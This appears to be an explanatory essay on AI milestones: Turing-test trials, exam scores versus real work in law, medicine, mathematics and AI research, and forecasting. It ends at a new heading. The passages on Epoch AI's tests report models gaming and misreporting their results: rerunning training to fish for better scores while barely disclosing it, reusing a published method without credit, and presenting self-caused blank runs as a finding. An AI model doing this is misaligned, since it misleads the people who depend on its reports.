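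People also make the opposite mistake, called the ELIZA effect after a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. ELIZA played a therapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions, and some users felt that it understood them. Both mistakes have affected the imitation game, so it matters how the machines passed it.

### Contests before language models

Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, paid for the first regular contests. He offered $100,000 for a program that could pass a full test and a smaller yearly prize for the most humanlike entry. At the first contest, held at the Computer Museum in Boston in 1991, ten judges drawn from the public typed messages to hidden programs and people. Each program or person kept to one announced subject, and the organisers asked the judges not to use trickery.

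Five of the ten judges mistook the winning program, PC Therapist, for a person. Its subject was whimsical conversation, so an answer that made no sense could pass as whimsy. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a person answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. One of them thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

Persuading half the judges was well above the 30% that later organisers used as a pass mark, but the limits on conversation topics made the result hard to take seriously. The organisers lifted those limits in the mid-1990s. In 2008 a program called Elbot persuaded three of twelve judges that it was human, one short of the pass mark. The last contest was held in 2019, and nobody had won the larger prizes by then.

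On 7 June 2014, after a contest at the Royal Society in London, the University of Reading announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, convinced 10 of 30 judges in five-minute chats that it was human. Its persona was a 13-year-old boy from Odessa writing in his second language, which excused its bad grammar, ignorance and habit of changing the subject. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it online how many legs a camel has, it replied that the number was between two and four, perhaps three.

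With a sample of only 30, ten successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 19% to 51%. The contest therefore could not show that the program's rate was above 30%, even if Turing had meant 30% as a pass mark rather than a forecast. It did show that a program with a good excuse for its bad answers can fool a fair number of people for five minutes. Newspapers reported the announcement as historic and printed objections within days.

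### GPT-4.5 against real people

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run the most careful trials of the imitation game. They included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, as a control. If judges cannot tell it from a person, something is wrong with the judges or the set-up.

In Jones and Bergen's early studies, each judge talked to one hidden partner and then guessed whether it was a person. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they put the game on a public website. Judges took GPT-4 for human in 49.7% of games with the best prompt tried, ELIZA in 22%, and the older GPT-3.5 in 20%. They took real people for human only 66% of the time. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported a controlled version with five-minute chats, in which judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and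 real people 67%.

GPT-4 was 16 points behind people in the 2023 paper and 13 points behind in the 2024 paper, yet the first reported that it fell short of the human baseline and the second reported a pass. The 2024 claim depends on comparing GPT-4 with a coin toss, whereas Turing's own comparison was with how often a person succeeds in the same role. In this case the bar went down, contrary to the charge that it only ever goes up.

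The later experiments, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026, removed the ambiguity. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and had to choose which was the person. A machine that judges cannot distinguish from a person should win half its games. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 126 students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants, took part in five-minute games, and another 205 people from Prolific then took part in 15-minute games.

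Some models were told only that they were taking part in a Turing test. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used its slang.

| Machine | Picked as the human, 5 minutes | Picked as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
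| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators judged Meta's open model LLaMa-3.1-405B to be the human in 56% of five-minute conversations. That is statistically indistinguishable from 50%, so it counts as a pass in Turing's sense.

Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, whereas they would have split about evenly if they could not tell it from a person. They noticed a difference but misread it, so reversing their answers would have identified the machine 73% of the time. They tended to take small typing errors, gaps in knowledge and informal directness as signs of a person. The persona gave GPT-4.5 those traits, and the real people often matched the judges' idea of a human less well.

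The bottom of the table is more useful for judging the game as a test of intelligence. GPT-4o could write working programs and pass professional exams, but it did no better than ELIZA, which could do neither. Jones and Bergen had noticed in 2023 that some judges thought ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI and so concluded that it must be an uncooperative person. Judges probably recognized GPT-4o as an AI because it was polite, fluent and well informed.

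Instructions to adopt a persona raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36% to 73%, although the model's general ability was unchanged. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen's view that the models can appear human but are less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like". Somebody who wants to measure a machine's intelligence will not want the result to depend this much on the instructions, though a defender of the test can fairly reply that an actor needs a script too.

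The trials do not show what would happen with more determined judges. The students did slightly better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. Researchers at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand set no time limit and, as in Turing's original game, had men imitate women as a benchmark. All but one of their participants identified GPT-4-Turbo. They tested an older model without Jones and Bergen's persona, so the two results do not contradict each other.

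### One study with opposite results

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) published a much larger study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, then had 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges decide whether the answers came from people or AI, in 72,191 trials. Their earlier manuscript, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the details. Three tasks used language (captioning a picture, giving the first word that a cue word brings to mind, and holding a conversation) and three used vision, such as naming the main colour in an image.

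In most trials a judge saw one answer, or read a finished conversation, and marked each source as human or machine. The researchers averaged the share of human answers that judges identified correctly and the share of machine answers that they identified correctly. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. For conversation the two shares were 66% and 47%, which average to about 0.57. For word association the average was 0.53. (A judge who marked everything as human would also get 0.5, but the judges did not do this.)

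By that measure the machines had nearly passed. The same researchers ran a live version on a phone app, in which a judge questioned a hidden person and GPT-3.5-Turbo at the same time. The judges identified the model correctly every time. They chose the topics themselves, asked about age and family, and sometimes got the model to identify itself as an AI. In a follow-up with a LLaMa model whose safeguards the team had switched off, 28 judges made some mistakes over 188 trials, but they did better as conversations got longer.

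Whether judges ask the questions or only read a transcript matters more than the number of trials, because only an interrogator, as in Turing's game, can follow up on a weak answer. The 72,191 trials are therefore good evidence about whether people recognise a machine's writing when they come across it, as on social media, but much weaker evidence about Turing's game. Most of the systems were also old by the time the paper came out.

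The AI judges were simple programs that learned from labelled examples. Without seeing the pictures, they correctly identified 83% of the machines' picture captions, compared with 46% for people. The machine answers therefore differed from the human ones in ways that people missed. In conversations between machines, human judges took Blenderbot, an older chatbot, for a person 67% of the time, compared with 64% for speakers in conversations between two real people. Yet it was the easiest machine for the trained program to detect.

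Zhang and colleagues also compared captioning systems' success at imitation with their ordinary accuracy scores, and found a weak relationship overall. GIT, for example, had a higher accuracy score than BLIP, but BLIP was the better imitator. The weak relationship fits the finding that GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. The researchers say they did not set out to measure intelligence, and their results give little reason to use imitation for that purpose.

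### How people reacted

Béchard noted that the 2025 preprint got little press. The journal version got much more, although GPT-4.5 was over a year old by then. In *AI has passed the Turing test*, Rao (2026) reported in *The Week* that two models had passed. Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* (2026) opened with the question of whether the boundary between human consciousness and artificial imitation had "officially dissolved". Jones and Bergen had cautioned that a pass shows neither consciousness nor human intelligence.

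In late October, two news stories published within a day of each other gave opposite impressions of how well machines can spot other machines. The Russian site SecurityLab published Antipov's (2026) *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* ("Humanity failed the Turing test, and the machines turned out smarter than the judges"). Digital Trends then published Agarwal's (2026) *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, which reported on a separate study in which seven chatbots acted as judges and caught only three AI participants in 98 tests. Machines can be good or bad at spotting machines, depending on whether they have trained on labelled examples.

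Bergen responded that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures", and that the game increasingly measures humanlikeness. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* objected that nobody should claim this until a machine had passed under further conditions. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, reports that a group writing in *Science* in August 2026 would stop asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a person. The group also says that researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, although its focus on human likeness still influences debates about AGI.

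Each of these could be a case of raising the bar or a sensible correction. Two checks help to tell which. The first is whether anyone published the objection before a machine passed, since an objection first raised after the result deserves suspicion. The second is whether the replacement test predicts anything better than the old one did.

### Which objections came before the pass

The main objections to the imitation game were made long before any machine could win it. In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson imagined a game in which somebody puts a foot through a hole in a wall and tries to tell whether a person or a box of rocks is stepping on it. The box might do well without having anything else in common with a person. Gunderson argued that one successful imitation shows very little about what produced it.

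Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who saw the first Loebner contest, argued in 1994 that its rules rewarded programs for exploiting the judges' goodwill and the choice of subject, and did nothing to advance research. Twenty years later, Eugene Goostman's persona succeeded in much the same way as PC Therapist's whimsy had. The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford complained in 1995 that the imitation game is a poor experiment because it counts a failure to find a difference as success, and judges can fail to find one for many reasons. The typing errors that helped GPT-4.5 and the trained programs that outdid people on captions both support this criticism.

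Jones and Bergen also meet this standard. Bergen made his remark about humanlikeness after the pass, but in their 2023 paper, when their best machine was still well behind real people, they had already found that judges relied mainly on linguistic style (35% of decisions) and social and emotional traits (27%). They also wrote in that paper that intelligence in the narrow sense was not enough to pass.

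Even the request for harder conditions is not new. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under the rules they agreed on, three judges would each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in all. The computer would have to fool at least two judges and also rank as high for humanness as at least two of the people. Someone who wants a machine to pass that test before conceding is asking for conditions that both sides accepted more than 20 years before GPT-4.5.

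An early objection is not necessarily relevant, though. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block developed Shannon and McCarthy's lookup-table objection and compared the intelligence of such a machine to a toaster's. But GPT-4.5 is not a table of conversations, so Block's argument does not explain how it won.

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that the imitation game was too hard, while most critics said it was too easy. He imagined islanders who know of no flying things except seagulls and test for flight by checking whether an object's radar track looks like a gull's. Helicopters and jets would fail. Similarly, an intelligent machine that had not lived a human life would fail the imitation game, because an interrogator could ask whether "Flugly" would suit a glamorous film star or a child's teddy bear, and people answer such questions from a lifetime of half-conscious associations.

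Anyone who relied on French's argument in 1990 should have been the most impressed by a pass. Machines seem to have absorbed many of these associations from text. The word-association task in the 2026 study comes close to French's proposal, and human judges there did little better than guess. French wrote in *Science* in 2012 that huge stores of recorded data might let a computer answer such questions after all. In his original version, though, the interrogator surveyed people beforehand and compared the statistics. The trained programs did something closer to this, and they beat the human judges at word association by a wide margin.

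The charge that researchers raised the bar on the imitation game therefore mostly fails. It may hold for the general public, but hardly anyone outside the field wrote down in advance what would convince them. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* suggests that people's idea of a thinking being depends first on a human appearance and only then on coherent replies. If so, a typed conversation was never going to convince many people, and they could remain unconvinced without raising the bar.

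Chess also does well on this check. Shannon complained in the same 1950 paper that his method gave an impression of "relying too much on 'brute force' calculations" and played like a beginner with tremendous energy. People made almost exactly the same objection to Deep Blue in 1997. Hofstadter's case is less clear. He published his change of mind 15 months before Kasparov lost the match, but only when the loss was plainly coming, so judging him by the date alone gives him a little too much credit.

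### Whether the new test predicts anything better

Almost any written exam would distinguish GPT-4o from ELIZA, so an imitation game that cannot is easy to improve on as a sign of general ability. The work on general factors showed that a model's scores on some benchmarks predict its scores on others fairly well, and there is no comparable evidence for success at imitation. Replacing the game with a broad set of tasks was therefore an improvement for anyone interested in what a machine can do.

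Retiring the game completely would be a mistake, because it directly tests whether a machine can pass as a person to a stranger online. Exam scores are no substitute for that test, since GPT-4o's ability did not help it pass. Bergen points out that plenty of people would like to use bots to get strangers to hand over social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product. The result of 59% after 15 minutes is highly relevant to whether such bots could pass as people.

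A little evidence supports the harder versions of the game. When Jones and Bergen tripled the time, ELIZA's success fell from 23% to 17% while LLaMa's stayed at 56%, so the longer game separated a weak program from a strong one somewhat better. Part of the change may come from differences between the two groups of judges. The live judges in the 2026 study also improved with longer conversations. Two hours with a suspicious judge, as in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet, may well be a much better test than five minutes with a student, but nobody has yet shown that it predicts anything other than success in the game. The proposal in *Science* has no track record either, and it is too early to judge.

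Some objections to a test propose no replacement for it. *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in The American Scholar, starts from Ada Lovelace's remark that a computer can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On this view, each new feat shows how much people have learned about giving orders, and the machine is never thinking. The view is consistent, and it long predates today's models, so it wasn't invented in response to them. But no performance could ever count against it, so every possible test has a likelihood ratio of 1. It therefore predicts nothing about what the next machine will be able to do, and people who complain about the AI effect are right to be frustrated by it.

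After Deep Blue won, Go was the usual replacement for chess as a test of AI. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go. It took 19. His forecast was badly wrong, but Go was still a better test than chess, because AlphaGo's learning method, unlike chess search, went on to work on other problems. Critics were right again to call AlphaGo itself narrow, since it could only play Go, but that criticism would not have applied to its method.

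## Do exam scores carry over to real work?

People didn't expect AlphaGo to do anything except play Go, but they hope for more from a machine that passes an exam, because exams are already used to decide who may do certain jobs. A state that licenses lawyers after a bar exam assumes that the score carries over to legal work, and people are inclined to assume the same about a machine with the same score. Carry-over is the extent to which success on a test goes with success on the work that people take the test to represent. So far it has been poor for medical advice to the public and strong in mathematics.

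### GPT-4's exam results

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, listed the model's results on exams written for people. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile. GPT-3.5 had scored 213, around the 10th percentile. GPT-4 also reached the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate school admission test.

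Other rows of the table got less attention. On the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for American pupils up to the tenth grade, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150. A blank paper scores 37.5, because the contest gives some credit for unanswered questions. On the AMC 12, the version for older pupils, GPT-4 scored 60.

The bar exam figure became the famous one, and it depended heavily on who else sat the exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, pointed out that the 90th percentile came from people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Most candidates sit it in July, and many of those who come back in February have already failed once. Martínez compared the same 298 points with other groups:

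| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | not given |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last row is the best comparison between GPT-4 and newly qualified lawyers, since people who fail the exam cannot practise. The essays are also closer to lawyers' daily work than the multiple-choice questions are. Martínez estimated the last two rows from partial official data, so they are approximate. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but criticised how the original team had marked the essays. If their marks were about right, GPT-4's score of 298 was still enough to pass in every state that uses this exam, so the claim that it could pass is better supported than the percentile.

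Even a correct percentile would not show whether exam skill carries over to real work, because a correlation between exam scores and job performance measured in people need not hold for a machine. The bar exam also leaves out parts of the job. For example, it gives candidates any cases they need for its practical exercises, so it doesn't test whether they can find cases themselves. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT was probably running the weaker GPT-3.5, but no bar exam score would have ruled out the mistake.

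### Test questions in the training data

Language models learn by predicting text from a very large collection, much of it from the web, where old exam papers and worked answers are easy to find. If a test question was in the collection, which researchers call contamination, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out, and its score will be a poor guide to how it would handle a new question.

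OpenAI's report described a check for exam questions that had appeared in the training data. For each question, the researchers picked three random strings of 50 characters and searched the training data for them. They scored the exam with and without the questions that matched, and published the lower result. This search finds copies but misses questions that somebody has reworded or discussed.

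A much simpler experiment that month suggested that the problem was real. Horace He, a software engineer, gave GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. The model, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021, solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If GPT-4 had been equally good at both sets, the chance of all ten successes being on the older problems would have been 1 in 184,756. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, publicised the result and argued that the exam scores should be treated with the same suspicion.

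Contamination doesn't affect every model equally. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark. Several families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, but the leading models at the time did about as well on both sets. A suspicious score is therefore a good reason to test the model on new questions, but it isn't enough by itself to conclude that the model has learned nothing.

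Leaked questions also can't explain a case where a model gets the answers right alone and the people using it get them wrong.

### The Oxford medical trial

Andrew Bean, a doctoral student at the University of Oxford, led a randomised trial of this situation, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Doctors wrote ten scenarios. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives the examples of a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is always exhausted and out of breath. The researchers first gave the scenarios to three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, from the Canadian company Cohere. They then randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to use one of the models or any other source they liked, usually a search engine. Each person had to name the likely condition and choose what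 to do next, such as see a doctor or go to hospital.

| Who assessed the scenarios | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | about 56% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | about 44% |
| People using other sources | over 40% | similar to people using the models |

A model alone was nearly three times as likely to identify the medical condition as a person using it. People with a search engine also identified the condition more often than people with a chatbot, a difference that Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News was statistically meaningful (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

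Participants tended to give information bit by bit, and often didn't know which details mattered. Small differences in wording changed the advice. Two people described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and the model correctly advised getting help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it was a migraine and advised resting in a dark room, which could be fatal in a real case. Some participants also ignored a correct diagnosis from the chatbot.

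Exam cases don't test whether a candidate can get a clear account from a patient. The case writer has already chosen which symptoms to include and put them in a sensible order, so the candidate only has to interpret them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first words and such a tidy case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by asking questions, and much of their skill goes into getting the patient's account. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis that doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's own account agreed with the final one in 66 cases, or about 83%.

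Without users, the models named the condition 95% of the time but chose the right next step only 56% of the time, so their medical knowledge didn't fully carry over even to a closely related question about the same patient. Bean's team also tested whether standard medical questions or simulated patients could predict how real users would fare, and found that neither did. This supports a criticism in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, that most benchmarks test a model once and don't measure how it interacts with people.

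### Later medical studies

The three models in the Oxford trial were among the best available in late 2024, and models have improved greatly since. The later studies changed the models, the users or the setting, so none is a direct replication, but together they help separate the possible causes.

Newer models have the same difficulty at the start of a case. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on tests at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham that included GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4. All the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had the full data. But more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an adequate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the first few symptoms. No members of the public took part, so confused users cannot be the whole explanation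 for these failures.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* also cites a 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. In more than half of the cases that doctors had classed as emergencies, the service advised seeking care within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. When the description included a friend or relative playing down the symptoms, the odds that the advice in borderline cases would shift were 11.7 times as high, and most shifts were towards less urgent care. An effect of that size would raise a 5% chance to about 38%. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 36.6.

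Models' knowledge does carry over for users with some training, who do much better with a model than without one. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomised 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the rest. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did. The students had little difficulty describing the cases to the model, because the cases were already written up and they knew enough to pass on the important details.

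Better diagnosis does not necessarily lead to better outcomes for patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officer had AI help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because failure was rare, even 45% lower odds would prevent it in only about 9 patients in 1,000. The AI did no detectable harm, and any benefit was probably modest.

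The Oxford result is therefore solid for untrained people using the chatbots of late 2024. Some of the gap probably persists with today's models, but its size is unknown. A current model that asked better questions before answering could close much of it, and repeating the trial with the same scenarios would show whether that has happened.

### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, commissioned from mathematicians. The problems were unpublished, which reduces the chance that models saw them in training, and each has an answer that a program can check. The first three tiers range from hard undergraduate problems to ones that take specialists a long time, and tier 4 is harder still.

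According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 2.0% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on tier 4, where an Anthropic model had scored below 10% at the start of the year. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) gives 94% for September.

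Early in that climb, in December 2024, OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its model o3. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems, although Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed not to train on them. The version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored around 10% when Epoch AI tested it. Later scores are so high, and come from so many models, that this episode doesn't change the overall trend.

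Contest results improved over the same period. In 2024, AlphaProof and another system together reached the silver standard, but needed up to three days on some olympiad problems. The models that reached gold in July 2025 worked within the contestants' limit of four and a half hours a day and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

After the olympiad gold, it was still fair to doubt that contests were a good guide to research. Contestants know that each problem has a short solution, while a research mathematician may spend years on a statement that turns out to be false. But 15 months later, on 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents the proof and a version in Lean. The result also settles two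 other central conjectures, including the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed a month after the local smoothing proof.

In mathematics, strong contest results came before research success. A person who had treated the olympiad gold as strong evidence that machines would soon do important research mathematics would have been right, despite the objection that contests are artificial. But this is only one sequence of events in one field, judged in hindsight. It also doesn't show that contest skills caused the research success, since better training methods and more computing power could have raised both. That matters less for prediction, because a score can be a useful sign of an ability without causing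 it.

Mathematics has two features that most jobs lack. The work looks much like the test, with a precise statement to start from and a proof to hand in, whereas a doctor may have to question a patient to find the problem. A computer can also check the answer. People did contribute to the proofs. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. Mathematicians also choose which problems to work on, and neither the contests nor FrontierMath tests that part of the job.

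### AI research

AI research should resemble mathematics, because a researcher can test whether a new method does better. On METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, a score of 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches human experts. By the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 1.13 on five of the seven. Epoch AI warned that these tasks are unusually "clean", with quick feedback and few things going on at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

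In October 2026 Epoch AI ran a test closer to real work. It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). That method, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and neither model had seen the paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

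GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But Sol's method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores at similar running times and counted only the legitimate part of the gain. That part seems to have come from older methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. If a useless method's results vary randomly, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 standard deviations above its true level. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Anyone using these models for research would have to check all their work, which would use up much of the time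 they save.

Contamination usually makes a test too easy, but here the models also had trouble carrying out an idea they already knew. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO from their training data. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. In a separate run, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper, and the model still fell short of the original result.

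This test supports only limited conclusions. It used a single human invention that had worked well enough to publish. Most human researchers given the same computing time and request would also fail to match it, and Epoch AI didn't report a group of people attempting the task under those conditions. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier, and Kinniment and colleagues at METR also find rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research. Still, it is fair to conclude that a model could score above the human experts on RE-Bench without being able to do an AI researcher's whole job.

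In another 2026 study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions to which human researchers had unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most evidence of agents' progress in research comes from narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

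### Office work

Epoch AI's staff also tested the models on tasks from their own jobs, including designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Graders applied the standards they would apply to an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. On every task, the work would have needed revision or been sent back if a person had submitted it.

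The models mostly made errors of judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those blanks as a major finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style and had plenty of examples to copy, but it tried to show everything and produced a cluttered chart. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

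*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) directly compares benchmark rank with paid work by testing six models on Epoch AI's tasks. None of the six met the standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capability.

These results come from one small organisation whose staff chose the tasks and wrote the marking schemes. They may apply better to research groups than to, say, an insurance office.

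### When scores carry over

The best-supported condition for exam scores to carry over to real work is that the work arrives in the same form as the test, with the relevant information already collected. The Oxford trial is strong evidence for this because it was randomised and the models' knowledge was the same with and without users. The medical students' results are also consistent with this.

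Two studies of paid work from autumn 2025 suggest that the condition applies outside medicine. OpenAI built its benchmark GDPval by asking experienced professionals in 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, with a clear brief and any files needed. Other professionals then compared the human and AI results without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert on just under half of the tasks. A month later, Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the *Remote Labor Index*, which uses 240 complete projects that freelancers had done for pay, from animation to architecture. The best AI agent finished only 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept. GPT-5, which had scored 57% on Hendrycks's definition of AGI that same month, finished 1.7%.

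Differences in how well the two tests specify the work can't fully explain the gap in their results. The freelance projects also took people about 29 hours on average, roughly four times as long as the GDPval tasks, and many involved video or 3D models. Two reasonable samples of paid work gave results about 20 times apart, so "real work" is too vague to support a claim about whether exam scores carry over to it. Both sets of figures are a year old.

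Another condition is that somebody can check the answer quickly and cheaply. It is well established that AI has advanced fastest on such tasks, and AlphaProof shows how checking feeds directly into training. But it is still conjecture that mathematics scores carried over because checking was cheap. Epoch AI's research test gives some reason for doubt, because success there was also measurable. However, each check took hours on expensive chips and gave a noisy number, which a model could raise by repeating the run. A proof checker gives a firm yes or no in far less time, and rerunning it won't make a bad proof pass.

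Employers usually need the whole job done, while a test gives credit for parts of it. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, it would meet all ten 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Real errors tend to occur together, so the true figures would be less extreme, but a score can still rise a long way before anyone can stop checking the work, and the last few points can then make a large difference. Hong and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why AI's economic effects have lagged behind its scores, which is plausible, but their data can't establish it for the economy as a whole.

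It is also uncertain whether the remaining gaps will close as they did in mathematics, though some are already closing. Hong and colleagues removed the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable one on the first attempt, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step in its own daily work.

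## Do milestones help or mislead forecasters?

A forecast, such as one that models will soon do whole jobs, is hard to learn from unless people can tell afterwards whether it came true. Milestones have made this possible since the early days of AI. In a 1958 paper based on a talk the previous autumn, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that, within the same period, a computer would prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

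In 1958, Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Kasparov lost his match to Deep Blue 39 years later, and critics of AI quoted the forecast throughout that time. They seldom quote the paper's forecast that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs within ten years. That forecast probably did no better, but it is harder to check because nobody agrees on how to count theories, whereas chess has a recognized champion.

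They also misjudged what the champion would be able to do. They saw chess as one part of a general advance in problem solving, so they expected the theorem and the music at about the same time. The machine that finally won could produce neither. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about when a milestone will arrive and, separately, about which other abilities will come with it.

People who knew the programs well predicted the timing more accurately. In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet McCarthy £500 that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won. In 1990 Ray Kurzweil extended the steady rise in chess programs' strength and correctly expected a computer to beat the best human players by 2000. He could do this only because chess had ratings that went back years. Piet Hut had no such record to extend when he guessed that Go would take a hundred years, and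 his guess was too late, whereas Simon and Newell's was too early.

### Three years ahead

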